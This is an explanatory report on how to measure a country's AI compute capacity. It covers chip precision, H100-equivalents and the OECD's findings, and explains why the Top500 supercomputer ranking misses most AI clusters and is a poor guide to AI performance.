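# Measuring national AI compute capacity, and why supercomputer rankings such as the Top500 miss AI workloads

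## Decide what a national AI compute figure should count

National AI compute capacity is the computing power a country can use to develop and run AI. Governments want to measure it so they can plan research facilities and electricity supply, judge the effect of export controls, or compare themselves with other countries. There is no standard method. Many estimates start from the Top500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers by their speed at solving equations, because it is public and goes back to 1993. For example, *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) uses the peak speeds of the listed machines as a proxy for each country's capacity. But the list mainly tracks machines for science, so anyone estimating AI capacity has to decide what to count before choosing a dataset.

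### Hardware and units

Most current AI systems are machine learning models, which are very large sets of numbers called weights. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights until it gives useful outputs. Running the finished model on new input, for example to answer a question, is called inference. One training run takes far more computing than one answer, but inference usually takes more in total over a system's life, because developers train a model only a few times and people then use it constantly. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries, makes this point in *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023). A count limited to machines for training will therefore miss much of the AI work in a country.

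Both kinds of work consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers (matrices). An ordinary processor, or CPU, can do this, but slowly, because it is designed for many different tasks. An AI chip does many of the multiplications at once. The line between the two is not always clear. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which presents a dataset of about 500 large AI systems, counts an unfamiliar chip as an AI chip if it supports the number formats common in AI training, has units dedicated to matrix multiplication, has fast memory, and has already been used to train a notable model.

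A supercomputer links thousands of processors so that they can work on one problem, traditionally a scientific one. An AI cluster is a group of AI chips networked on one site for the same reason (Pilz and colleagues use the term "AI supercomputer"). Both are housed in data centres, buildings that supply power, cooling and network connections. In a co-location data centre, one company owns the building and its tenants own the servers. A cloud company rents out computing over a network, and a cloud region is a location where it runs data centres to do this. These categories overlap, so adding together lists of clusters, data centres and cloud regions may count the same chip three times.

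Computing speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, where one operation is a single arithmetic step on decimal numbers. FLOP without the "/s" is an amount of computation. A FLOP/s figure means little without its precision, the number of bits that store each number. Pilz and colleagues compare precision to writing a sum of money as $15,228,349,053.84 or as $15 billion. The longer form is more exact but takes up more memory. Scientific simulation often needs 64 bits. AI training mostly used 32 until the 2010s, moved to 16 late in that decade, and has since been moving to 8.

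A national compute figure depends heavily on the numerical precision chosen. Nvidia lists the main version of its H100 chip at 67 trillion FLOP/s for 64-bit matrix work. The same chip peaks at about 989 trillion at 16 bits and about 1,979 trillion at 8 bits, roughly 15 and 30 times as much. The datasheet prints twice those 16-bit and 8-bit figures because it assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a model. Pilz and colleagues use the figures without sparsity (the "dense" ones). Copying those printed figures instead would double the estimate of a country's capacity.

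A cluster's capacity is then the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each. xAI's Colossus, the leading cluster in March 2025, had 200,000 H100s and closely related chips. At 989 trillion FLOP/s each, they total 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, which is the figure Pilz and colleagues give.

Because such numbers are hard to picture, many researchers convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of one H100 at a stated precision. *AI Chip Sales*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses dense 8-bit speed. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that, by the same measure, the world's cumulative total had passed 15 million by January 2026. Pilz and colleagues analyse trends at 16 bits. The ratio between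 two chips' speeds can differ between 8 and 16 bits, so totals from the two sources need checking before they are added together.

### What the OECD asked, and what it found

The OECD blueprint defines AI compute as one or more "stacks" of hardware and software that can run specialised AI work efficiently. A stack is the set of chips, memory, storage, networking and programs that have to work together. The blueprint defines national AI compute capacity as "the totality of resources that can be used to support AI development and use" in pursuit of national policy goals.

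That definition is broad and awkward to measure. It includes anything that could serve AI, whether or not it does so today, and it ties the total to policy goals, which differ between countries. The expert group concluded that a single unit for all of AI compute had not been possible because the stack has so many components. This report mostly uses a narrower measure, installed AI capacity, which is the combined peak speed of the AI chips running in a country, whatever their owners use them for. It leaves out software and skill, but two people working from the same records should get the same figure.

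The blueprint sets out three questions for a government: how much AI compute the country has, how much it needs given its AI strategy, and how it compares with other countries. A supply figure is enough to answer only the first. Comparison also requires every country to make the same choices about what to count.

The OECD's main finding was that "no country today has sufficient data on, or a targeted plan for," its national AI compute capacity. It based this on public data, academic papers, expert interviews and a survey with 118 complete responses. Only 27% of respondents said they measured their AI compute capacity. Another 22% used some metrics irregularly, and 31% did not measure it at all.

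The OECD does not appear to have revised the finding, which is still on its web page for the blueprint. In *The geography of AI compute*, a post about a 2025 working paper, the OECD wrote that countries regard AI compute as a strategic asset but do not systematically track its distribution, availability and access. The OECD's own data have improved. Its methodology page, *AI compute*, describes automated queries that record which chip models cloud companies offer in each location, but the companies do not disclose how many chips they have there. In February 2026 the OECD also published a technical paper for the OECD.AI Index, a composite measure that compares countries' AI capabilities but does not count their chips.

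Recent evidence from the United Kingdom supports the same conclusion. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) said in *Data centres and the UK National Accounts* (August 2026) that there are no regularly updated official data sources on data centres, and that it cannot separate investment in them from other investment. "No country" is still a strong phrase, since a government may hold unpublished figures. The bigger change since 2023 came from outside government, when Epoch AI released a tool in October 2026 that estimates national shares of AI compute from customs records. Ministries can now at least find an estimate, even if they dispute it.

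### The choices an estimator has to make

**Peak speed or work delivered.** Peak speed is easy to calculate by multiplying the number of chips by the manufacturer's figure for each. Real jobs fall short of it by varying amounts. A poor network leaves chips waiting for data, although Pilz and colleagues note that an owner can usually replace it for about 10–20% of the cluster's cost. Software also matters. AMD's MI300X has a higher peak speed than Nvidia's H100, but the analysis firm SemiAnalysis judged it less useful for large-scale training. Peak speed can be very misleading for inference. Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for sale in China, has about one-seventh of the H100's peak speed but comes close to it on some inference tasks because its memory is fast.

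The alternative is to estimate the computation that the chips actually complete:

work delivered (FLOP) = peak speed (FLOP/s) × utilisation × seconds in use

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a job achieves while it runs. It is closer to what a country gets from its hardware, but measuring it requires records that usually only the operator has.

**Installed, allocated or used.** A chip can be installed and allocated to a group but sit idle. The OECD suggests that governments ask whether existing supply differs from available supply, and why. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* makes a related distinction for companies, covering the compute that AI developers use rather than what they own. If a facility also does other work, such as running weather models, a figure for AI use has to include only the share of its time spent on AI.

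A national figure can count only large systems or all AI compute. Pilz and colleagues include a system only if it had at least 1% of the leading system's performance when it opened, so the threshold rises as the leading system improves. It was below 1,000 H100-equivalents until August 2024 and had reached 2,000 by March 2025, so a cluster of 1,500 would have qualified if it opened in July 2024 but not in March 2025. This rule is reasonable for studying the largest systems, but it could exclude most of a small country's compute. The OECD's earlier post *Measuring compute capacity* counts even data science laptops and workstations as AI compute, which nobody could list individually.

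The OECD blueprint warns that ten supercomputers are not equivalent to one machine as fast as all ten combined, because a job cannot run across them. This limit is less strict than it was, since Google DeepMind and OpenAI have trained large models across several campuses, but it is still sensible to publish the size of the largest cluster next to the total.

**Running or planned.** Including planned systems can greatly inflate a count. The operational systems in Pilz and colleagues' dataset held about 830,000 H100s and H200s, and the planned ones, which they left out of their analysis, would have added another 920,000 H100s. The ONS also cautions that a proposed data centre will not necessarily be built. A figure for existing capacity needs a date too. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, so a total from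 last year may already be far too low.

A national figure can count compute on the country's territory, compute its nationals own, or compute they can use. The OECD leaves each country to decide whether a foreign company's machines on its territory, or machines abroad, count as domestic. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, explains that a state can assert jurisdiction both over what happens on its territory and over companies of its nationality wherever they operate, so two countries can claim the same data centre. Neither location nor ownership determines access, since a researcher may be unable to use a nearby cluster but able to rent one overseas. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) does not give national totals. It reports documented facilities and commitments by type, on the ground that a national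 supercomputer is not equivalent to a private training cluster.

### One country, two totals

The table below shows invented compute holdings for a hypothetical country, with every chip count in H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision. The industry ministry counts everything running in the country and rates it at peak speed. The research ministry counts only what public researchers can use for AI without paying.

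| Holding | Peak capacity | Industry ministry | Research ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| National supercomputer, 60% of its time spent on AI | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,400 |
| Foreign cloud company's site | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Twenty university clusters, all used for AI | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Private companies' clusters | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Campus announced for 2028 | 60,000 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **87,000** | **27,000** | **3,400** |

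Both ministries' totals are correct, though one is about eight times the other. A press release that included the announced campus would give 87,000. If the research ministry also estimated work delivered, and its users reached 35% utilisation around the clock, the 3,400 would do the work of 1,190 H100s at full speed, or about 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. A policy can also change one total without changing the other. If the government bought researchers access to 2,000 of the cloud company's chips, the research ministry's figure would rise to 5,400 and the industry ministry's would stay the same.

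### Match the count to the purpose

For planning research access, the research ministry's approach works better. The count should cover capacity allocated to researchers, including small clusters and rented cloud time, and should apply the AI share. Counting peak speed across the territory would hide a shortage. Small machines matter especially where the policy is to "scale out", the OECD's term for spreading many modest systems widely. In Thailand and Indonesia, the OECD's examples, universities have installed several smaller AI clusters with government support.

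For industrial policy, the figure should count capacity installed in the country, broken down by owner, with the largest cluster shown separately and planned sites on their own line. The largest cluster matters because what the OECD calls a "scale-up" policy aims at training the biggest models. If the goal is independence from foreign suppliers, the breakdown should also include the chip maker. In *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, says it is hard to envision any sovereign compute project outside China being wholly free of US technology in the near term.

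Analysts of export controls need to know how much computing power a country obtains over a period, by chip model, more than how much it already has. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another US think tank, estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all AI chip exports there and no smuggling took place. Approving exports of one Nvidia model, the B30A, would cut that advantage to less than four times. Peak speed suits this purpose because a regulator can find it in a chip's specifications before any sale. The H20 shows why analysts should also record memory bandwidth.

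An electricity planner should count megawatts and include computing unrelated to AI, since the grid has to supply that too. Megawatts can be estimated from the number of chips, but it is easy to get wrong. Colossus needed about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip, while the H100's rated maximum is 0.7 kilowatts. The planner also needs to include planned sites, which most other counts should keep separate, and allow for some never opening. British data centres that serve outside customers used an estimated 4.5 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 2% of the electricity taken from the grid, according to government figures cited by the ONS. The ONS also cites a projection by the consultancy Oxford Economics that planned developments will add around 6.2 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, more than double current levels.

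## Read the Top500 list for what it records and what it leaves out

The Top500 is convenient for estimators because it describes each machine individually. Its organisers compiled the first edition in 1993 for a small conference in Mannheim, Germany, and did not plan to repeat it. They made a second list later that year and found it useful to compare the two. They have published an update every June and November since, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), the press release for the June 2026 edition.

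The Top500 list ranks the 500 fastest supercomputers whose owners chose to run a test and submit the result, though people usually describe it as the world's 500 fastest. *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025), an article in the trade publication The Next Platform, calls them the machines that "happened to submit" scores.

### How a machine gets an entry

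An owner who wants a place on the list runs Linpack, also called HPL, and submits the score through the organisers' website. Linpack times a machine while it solves a very large set of linear equations, such as 3x + 2y = 12, in which each unknown is only multiplied by a number. The owner chooses the number of equations, n, which is also the number of unknowns.

The program fills a table of n rows and n columns with random numbers, one row for each equation, and distributes blocks of the table among the processors. It then works through the columns from left to right. In each column it finds the largest remaining number, moves the row containing it to the top of the unfinished part, and subtracts multiples of that row from the rows below to eliminate one unknown from them. This leaves the last equation with a single unknown. The program solves for it, substitutes the value into the equation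 above to find the next unknown, and continues up to the first equation. It then checks the answer against the original equations, and a run with too large an error does not count.

Nearly all the work is in the subtractions. When k columns remain, the program updates about k² numbers, with one multiplication and one subtraction for each. Adding up 2k² over all the columns gives about (2/3)n³ operations, so:

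Rmax (FLOP/s) ≈ (2/3)n³ ÷ seconds taken

LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, China, led the list in June 2026. Its benchmark run solved 37,647,359 equations, the n listed in that edition's data file (Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026), which takes about 3.6 × 10²² operations. At LineShine's Rmax of 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the run lasted about four and a half hours. At the listed power of 42.2 megawatts, it used roughly 190 megawatt-hours of electricity.

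Owners choose a large n because it raises the score. With a bigger table, each processor does more arithmetic for every number it fetches from elsewhere in the machine. According to its entry, LineShine reached only half of its Rmax with 29.9 million equations. Memory limits how large n can be. LineShine's table had about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ numbers of eight bytes each, or 11.3 million gigabytes.

Each entry in the data file also gives the theoretical peak (Rpeak), the power draw, the number of cores, the processor and network models, the site, the country, the year and a broad sector such as "Research" or "Industry". It has no field for AI use or for the number of AI chips. The number of cores doesn't show how many chips there are, because a single chip may have more than a hundred cores. Owners also leave some fields empty. Five of the top 20 machines in June 2026 had no power figure, including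 Microsoft's Eagle in seventh place, so an electricity planner cannot get a full total by adding up the column.

TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) notes that Rpeak is calculated from the processor's advertised clock rate. LineShine reached 80% of its Rpeak on Linpack, while Aurora, a US government machine, reached 51%. Owners do not seem to calculate Rpeak in the same way, which makes it harder to use for comparing installed AI capacity, though it may still be a better starting point than Rmax because it counts a country's chips whether or not they run Linpack well. ABCI 3.0 in Japan and Maximus-02 in the United States both use Nvidia's H200 chip. Maximus-02 has 56% more cores, yet its Rpeak is 89% higher and its Rmax only 8% higher. The extra cores cannot explain the whole difference in Rpeak, so the two submissions probably used different clock rates. The small difference in Rmax may mean that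 Maximus-02 has a network less suited to Linpack, or that its owner spent less time tuning the test.

### How entries become national figures

Two common ways to turn the list into a national figure are to count each country's systems and to add up their Rmax. The two methods can rank countries in opposite orders. In November 2022 China had more systems than the United States (32% of the list versus 25%) but a much smaller share of the summed Rmax (11% versus 44%), so the average US machine was about five times as fast as the average Chinese one.

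By June 2026 China had a small share of the listed systems and a larger share of their total Rmax. The table below uses system counts from *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) and the list's total Rmax of 18.73 exaFLOP/s from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). Calculating exact Rmax shares would require adding up all 500 rows by country. The 19 fastest machines have 63% of the total, so adding up only those rows gives each country a minimum share. The last column adds an estimate for the country's other machines, assuming each has the average speed of the remaining 481, which is 14.5 petaFLOP/s (1,000 petaFLOP/s make one exaFLOP/s).

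| Country | Systems | Share of systems | Rmax of its machines in the top 19 (exaFLOP/s) | Minimum share of Rmax | Estimated share of Rmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 162 | 32% | 5.26 | 28% | 40% |
| Japan | 44 | 9% | 0.59 | 3% | 6% |
| Germany | 41 | 8% | 1.00 | 5% | 8% |
| China | 30 | 6% | 2.20 | 12% | 14% |

The estimates are rough, because one country's smaller machines may be faster than another's. China's result does not depend on the estimates, since LineShine alone has 12% of the total listed performance. China's share was about 2% a year earlier. The data file dates LineShine to 2025, so even the timing of the jump reflects when the owner reported the machine.

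Another weakness of counting systems is that it ignores their speed. LineShine counts as one system, and so does the machine in 500th place, which is more than 800 times slower. The count also depends on how owners divide up their hardware. The University of Bristol's Isambard-AI has two entries in June 2026, one for each phase of construction. Phase 2 scored 216.5 petaFLOP/s and phase 1 scored 7.4, so the United Kingdom gets two systems for what most people would call one facility. Summing Rmax avoids both problems and is the better choice if an estimator has to pick one measure.

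Either measure depends on the country field, which doesn't show who controls a machine. Maximus-02 is in Buffalo, New York, and counts as American, but its owner, Core42, is an Abu Dhabi company. Grouping countries by region also changes the comparison. Europe had about 154 systems in June 2026, close to the US total, but no single European country had more than 41.

### Why ten small machines do not equal one large one

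A sum of Rmax scores adds up speeds that machines reached on separate problems. Suppose a country has ten machines, each with a tenth of LineShine's speed and memory. Their scores add up to the same 2.198 exaFLOP/s, but none of them could attempt the problem LineShine solved, which had an n of 37.6 million. Each can hold a table with only a tenth as many numbers, which limits n to 37.6 million divided by the square root of ten, or about 11.9 million.

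Jobs that do fit on a small machine take longer. If training a model takes nine days on the large machine, it takes about three months on one of the small ones, assuming the same efficiency. Splitting the job between all ten would require constantly sending data between sites over links much slower than a supercomputer's internal network.

The difference matters less when the work consists of many independent jobs. Ten machines may be better than one for ten universities that each want to train a small model, or for a company answering questions from users in different cities. Countries with similar numbers of systems can differ a lot in the size of their largest machine. Germany's fastest, JUPITER Booster, scored 1.000 exaFLOP/s and Japan's fastest, Fugaku, scored 0.442.

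### Who uses the list as a national measure

The OECD blueprint compares countries using the November 2022 list as a proxy for AI compute capacity, but cautions that the list does not show which machines are specialised for AI. Readers who quote the OECD's country shares often leave out that caveat.

In past editions, the Government AI Readiness Index from the British consultancy Oxford Insights also used listed supercomputers as one indicator, and the Global AI Index from the news company Tortoise Media drew on the list for its infrastructure component. Both rankings have changed their indicators over time, so readers need the methodology for the year in question. An index that counts systems can score a country with several modest machines above a country with one powerful machine. Combining the count with dozens of other indicators also makes it hard to see how much a missing machine affects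 a country's score.

*Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* uses peak speeds (Rpeak), which reflect the size of machines better than a count does, but owners calculate Rpeak in different ways. The list probably suits this study of science better than it suits a ministry estimating AI capacity, because many of the top machines belong to public research centres. The study's country figures still leave out every machine that nobody submitted to the list.

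### The case for the list

The Top500 list is a common and sensible place to start because its data are open and anyone can repeat a calculation. Its *Statistics* page lets readers extract one country's machines and has charts going back to the first edition. Few other sources on computing name the machine, its site and its processor in a form that outsiders can check.

The scores are also measured on working machines, which must run for hours without a serious fault to finish Linpack. A press release, by contrast, can give a system's "AI performance" at whatever precision produces the largest number, and may describe hardware that has not arrived. Because every owner runs the same kind of test, a score from 1993 is comparable with one from 2026.

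The Top500 list covers public machines in some regions very well. *TOP500 June 2026* reports that the list now includes all operational supercomputers of EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing programme. Someone estimating compute in Finland or Spain can be fairly confident of finding the main national research machine and its chip model there.

The Top500 test has stayed the same while the group of owners taking part has changed. China's share of listed systems fell from 32% in November 2022 to 6% in June 2026. This doesn't show that China scrapped most of its supercomputers, because the fall reflects a rising entry threshold and owners who stopped reporting as well as retirements, and the list doesn't show how much each contributed.

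Linpack also measures only one kind of work. The organisers publish results for a second test, HPCG, which is closer to scientific programs that spend much of their time moving data. LineShine scores 0.022 exaFLOP/s on HPCG, 1% of its Linpack score. Fugaku is ninth on Linpack but third on HPCG. AI work also differs from Linpack, mainly because it rarely needs 64-bit precision.

### Why most large AI machines are missing

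The list includes some AI clusters. Eagle is part of Microsoft's Azure cloud and runs on H100s. Nebius and Core42, which rent out AI computing, had machines in 15th and 18th place in June 2026, and the Japanese company SoftBank had one in 21st. These entries show that cloud companies can run Linpack if they want to.

Most of the largest AI developers do not submit their main clusters to the Top500. Tom's Hardware's *AMD supercomputers take gold and silver in latest Top500* noted that the June 2025 edition did not include the machines used by xAI and OpenAI. No xAI system is in the top ten of either 2026 edition, and Microsoft's highest entry is still Eagle, which dates from 2023.

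Incentives explain much of this. A national laboratory can show its government a high rank in return for public money. A cloud company gains little from one, because its customers care about price, availability and the speed of their own programs. Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* that running HPL "becomes a distraction" for those building private clusters.

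The test itself need not take long. Eagle solved 11.8 million equations in a little over half an hour at its Rmax of 561 petaFLOP/s. Preparation takes more work. Engineers have to set up the program, tune it and usually run it more than once, and during a full-scale run the whole cluster is unavailable for training or for paying customers. An owner would normally run Linpack in a new AI cluster's first months, when the cluster is most valuable because newer chips have not yet appeared.

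Secrecy is another reason companies leave clusters off the list. An entry shows the chip model, number of cores, network type and often the power draw. From these, a competitor could work out roughly how many chips the company has in one place and what size of model it could train there. Companies announce large clusters when it suits them, but in a press release they can choose which details to disclose.

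A single missing machine can matter a lot, as a rough calculation for xAI's Colossus shows. Its 200,000 chips have a combined peak of about 13.4 exaFLOP/s at 64-bit precision. If Colossus reached 66% of its peak, as Eagle did, it would score about 8.9 exaFLOP/s, which is four times LineShine's score and nearly half the total for all 500 machines in June 2026. Colossus might do worse in practice, since a larger machine is harder to keep busy, but even at half that efficiency it would rank first, with about twice LineShine's score.

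The bottom of the list is just as incomplete. In November 2026 a machine needed 2.857 petaFLOP/s to qualify, which takes about 65 H100s at Eagle's efficiency. Epoch AI counts more than 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide, so a very large number of clusters must exist that would qualify if their owners submitted a result. For a country with many private clusters, the list's total is therefore a minimum and could be a small fraction of the real figure.

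### Why Chinese figures are especially unreliable

Chinese owners had largely stopped submitting their most powerful machines before LineShine appeared. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) said of the November 2025 list that China was known to have several exascale-class systems (around one exaFLOP/s or more) but no longer took part. A common explanation is US trade restrictions, which have targeted several Chinese supercomputing centres. Publishing a machine's design could draw attention to its suppliers.

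LineShine's entry in June 2026 looked like a possible Chinese return to the list. It uses Chinese-designed processors and no separate AI chips, so its owner could publish the result without revealing any dependence on American hardware. The November edition added little. TOP500 (2026) said there were no reports of any other big system from China. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026), a Russian report on the November list, did pick out one new Chinese entry, a China Telecom cloud system with processors from Hygon and accelerators from MetaX, both Chinese suppliers. The entry is evidence of domestic AI hardware, but one cloud system is weak evidence of how much of that hardware China has.

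Two of the missing machines are fairly well known. Morgan (2026), in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, puts OceanLight in Qingdao at 1.5 exaFLOP/s and Tianhe-3A in Guangzhou at 2.05, and strongly suspects that there are more. If both reached 80% of those speeds on Linpack, as LineShine reached 80% of its peak, they would add about 2.9 exaFLOP/s. That would raise China's minimum share of the June 2026 total from 12% to 23%, without counting any of its AI clusters.

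The list also includes many machines at cloud and telecommunications companies, mainly Chinese. Morgan leaves these out when he analyses a new edition because he thinks they "skew the list away from its HPC purpose" (HPC is high-performance computing, the traditional work of supercomputers). These companies can get an entry by running Linpack on a group of ordinary servers, even if the servers normally do something else. This may explain much of the 2022 result, in which China had nearly a third of the systems but a ninth of the performance. Ordinary cloud servers could have raised China's count while its best scientific machines were absent from the list.

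Morgan's choice is reasonable for studying scientific computing but would be a mistake in an AI estimate, because cloud companies own much of the relevant hardware. An estimator should keep those rows and use the processor field to check whether each machine has AI chips.

### Fewer new machines in November 2026

A few machines can determine whether the Top500 list appears to be growing or stagnating. Total Rmax rose by 4.4% in the six months to November 2026, to 19.57 exaFLOP/s, after rising by 25% in the previous six months. LineShine accounted for well over half of that earlier increase. Only 27 new systems entered the list in November, which TOP500 called the lowest number ever recorded "by a wide margin", and the top ten did not change. The fastest newcomer, HANGANG, at a South Korean research institute, entered in 12th place with 342.6 petaFLOP/s and supplied a large part of that edition's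 growth.

*China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links the shortage of new systems to AI data centres, which are taking up the new hardware. This is plausible because supercomputing centres and AI companies now compete for many of the same chips, but the effect is hard to separate from other causes. Morgan blames tight budgets for the slowdown in supercomputer performance that was already visible in June. ServerNews describes a mature market with most of the progress in the lower ranks, where the entry threshold rose by 7.3% in six months.

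*Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), from the Russian publisher Открытые системы, reports that the list's organisers noted a shift towards AI "factories", and from systems built for record performance to systems that handle a large volume of work for many users. Their remark does not include an estimate of how many AI machines are missing from the list or a proposal for including them. The same article quotes an Epoch AI estimate that five US cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

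The list's total Rmax grew by 31% in the year to November 2026, far less than the 2.5-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates for quarterly AI chip sales. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Rmax measures the 64-bit performance of all listed machines, while the sales figure covers only new chips, measured at lower precision. But a government that projected its AI capacity from the list's growth rate would probably underestimate it by more with each edition.

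## Convert a supercomputer's score into AI performance

A Linpack score measures speed at 64-bit precision, so an estimator has to convert it before using it in an AI figure. Multiplying every score by the same number doesn't work, because the ratio of peak 16-bit speed to Linpack score varies between machines. It is about 5 for Japan's Fugaku and 68 for CHIE-4, the SoftBank machine in 21st place. A better method is to work out how many AI chips each machine has and multiply by the speed of one chip.

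### Why 64-bit speed stopped tracking AI speed

On a chip without special hardware for matrices, halving the precision roughly doubles the speed, because two 32-bit numbers fit in the space of one 64-bit number and the circuits can process both at once. Such a chip is about four times as fast at 16 bits as at 64, and eight times as fast at 8 bits. Nvidia's P100, released in 2016, followed this pattern. When most chips had similar ratios between these speeds, a machine twice as fast on Linpack was usually about twice as fast for AI too.

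The V100, released a year later, added tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices in one step. These accepted only 16-bit inputs, so the V100's 16-bit speed was six times the P100's, while its 64-bit speed was about 50% higher. Pilz and colleagues say that speeds at different precisions were highly correlated before tensor cores and diverged drastically afterwards.

Low-precision arithmetic also needs smaller circuits. Multiplying two four-digit numbers by hand takes sixteen single-digit products, while multiplying two two-digit numbers takes four. The size of a multiplier circuit grows in a similar way, so many more 8-bit multipliers than 64-bit ones fit into the same area of silicon.

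The table below gives peak speeds in trillion FLOP/s, without sparsity. Nvidia and AMD published the figures for their own chips, and the Rubin figures are from Nvidia's January 2026 announcement. The 64-bit figures for the two Chinese chips, and the 16-bit figure for the unnamed one, come from *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), which describes training AI models of atoms on two Chinese supercomputers.

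| Chip | 64-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit ÷ 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia P100 (2016) | 5.3 | 21 | – | – | 4 |
| Nvidia V100 (2017) | 7.8 | 125 | – | – | 16 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 67 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 15 |
| AMD MI300A (2023) | 123 | 981 | 1,961 | – | 8 |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 37 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 61 |
| Nvidia B300 (2025) | 1.3 | 2,250 | 4,500 | about 14,000 | about 1,700 |
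| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 33 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 121 |
| Unnamed chip in China's CNIS | 32.7 | 470 | – | – | 14 |
| LX2 (LineShine) | 60.3 | about 241 (estimate) | – | – | about 4 |

The ratio stayed near 15 from the V100 to the H100 because Nvidia also added matrix units for 64-bit work. It rose sharply with the B200 and B300, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

One Rubin chip counts as 4.0 H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision and 8.8 at 8-bit, so a government that buys Rubin chips could more than double the reported size of its purchase by using the 8-bit figure instead of the 16-bit one.

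### Newer chips with less 64-bit hardware

Nvidia has reduced the 64-bit hardware in some of its new chips. Dongarra and Luszczek (2025) note in *HPL-MxP Benchmark* that moving from Nvidia's H100 generation to Blackwell lowers 64-bit performance. A centre that replaced each H100 with a B200 would more than double its 16-bit speed but lower its theoretical 64-bit speed by about 45%.

The B300 has almost no 64-bit hardware. Counting the AI chips alone, a cluster would need about 2,200 B300s running at full peak to reach the 2.857 petaFLOP/s that the November 2026 list required. At 8 bits, those chips equal about 5,000 H100s. Well under a hundred H100s would qualify, so a large, modern AI cluster could miss the list even if its owner wanted a place. Rubin has more 64-bit hardware than the B300 but is only half as fast as the H100 at that precision.

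Scientists who need 64-bit results can emulate them on low-precision units, using a family of methods named after the mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki. One version replaces each large number with its remainders after division by several small numbers. For example, to multiply 7 by 8 using the divisors 3, 5 and 7, the method replaces 7 with the remainders 1, 2 and 0, and 8 with 2, 3 and 1. Multiplying each pair and keeping only the remainder gives 2, 1 and 0. The only whole number below 105 (3 × 5 × 7) with those remainders is 56. The chip does the same with whole matrices, replacing one accurate multiplication with a series of quick, low-precision ones.

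*FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (Mazumder, Calotoiu and Hoefler, 2026) tested versions of the method that use 8-bit integers, 8-bit floating-point numbers and 4-bit floating-point numbers on three current Blackwell chips. All three versions ran faster than the chips' own 64-bit units. The largest gain was 83 times on the B300, mostly because that chip's 64-bit units are so slow.

Emulation also has to keep up with changes in AI hardware. Early versions relied on 8-bit integers, but Nvidia reduced integer speed in the B300 and Rubin, so Uchino and Ozaki (2026) developed a version for 8-bit floating-point numbers in *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization*. According to *Ozaki 2.5* (2026), the switch added work because the chip has to break up its inputs before it can multiply them. The same paper reports that Nvidia's material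 presents emulation as the direction for 64-bit matrix multiplication.

Emulation makes the loss of 64-bit hardware less serious for science, but it speeds up only matrix multiplication, and many scientific programs spend their time on other operations. Emulation could also make Linpack scores harder to interpret. Linpack's rules require 64-bit arithmetic. If the organisers accepted emulated runs, some machines' scores would rise sharply without any change in hardware, and a chart of national totals would show growth that had not happened.

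### Eagle and Fugaku

Microsoft's Eagle scored 561 petaFLOP/s on the Top500 and Japan's Fugaku scored 442, a ratio of 1.3. Pilz and colleagues estimate that, at 8-bit precision, Eagle can perform about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and Fugaku 4.3 × 10¹⁸, a ratio of nearly 7.

The difference comes from the chips. Fugaku uses ordinary processors without separate AI chips, and its 8-bit speed is eight times its 64-bit peak (Rpeak), as expected if speed doubles each time precision is halved. Eagle uses H100 AI chips, and its 8-bit speed is about 34 times its 64-bit peak. By Top500 score, a country with one Fugaku would seem to have almost 80% of the capacity of a country with one Eagle, but it would have only about 15% of the AI capacity.

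Fugaku remains a strong machine for its intended work, mainly simulation. It also held an early record at low precision. Dongarra and Luszczek describe how it passed one exaFLOP/s on a mixed-precision test when its ordinary Linpack score was just over 0.4 exaFLOP/s. Machines with AI chips have since far exceeded that record.

### LineShine

LineShine ranks first on the Top500 and uses no separate AI chips. Technology and policy experts told Reuters that its result did not show China had the world's fastest computer for AI (The Express Tribune, 2026). On HPL-MxP, a version of Linpack that allows lower precision, LineShine came fourth in June 2026 with 7.92 exaFLOP/s, 3.6 times its Linpack score.

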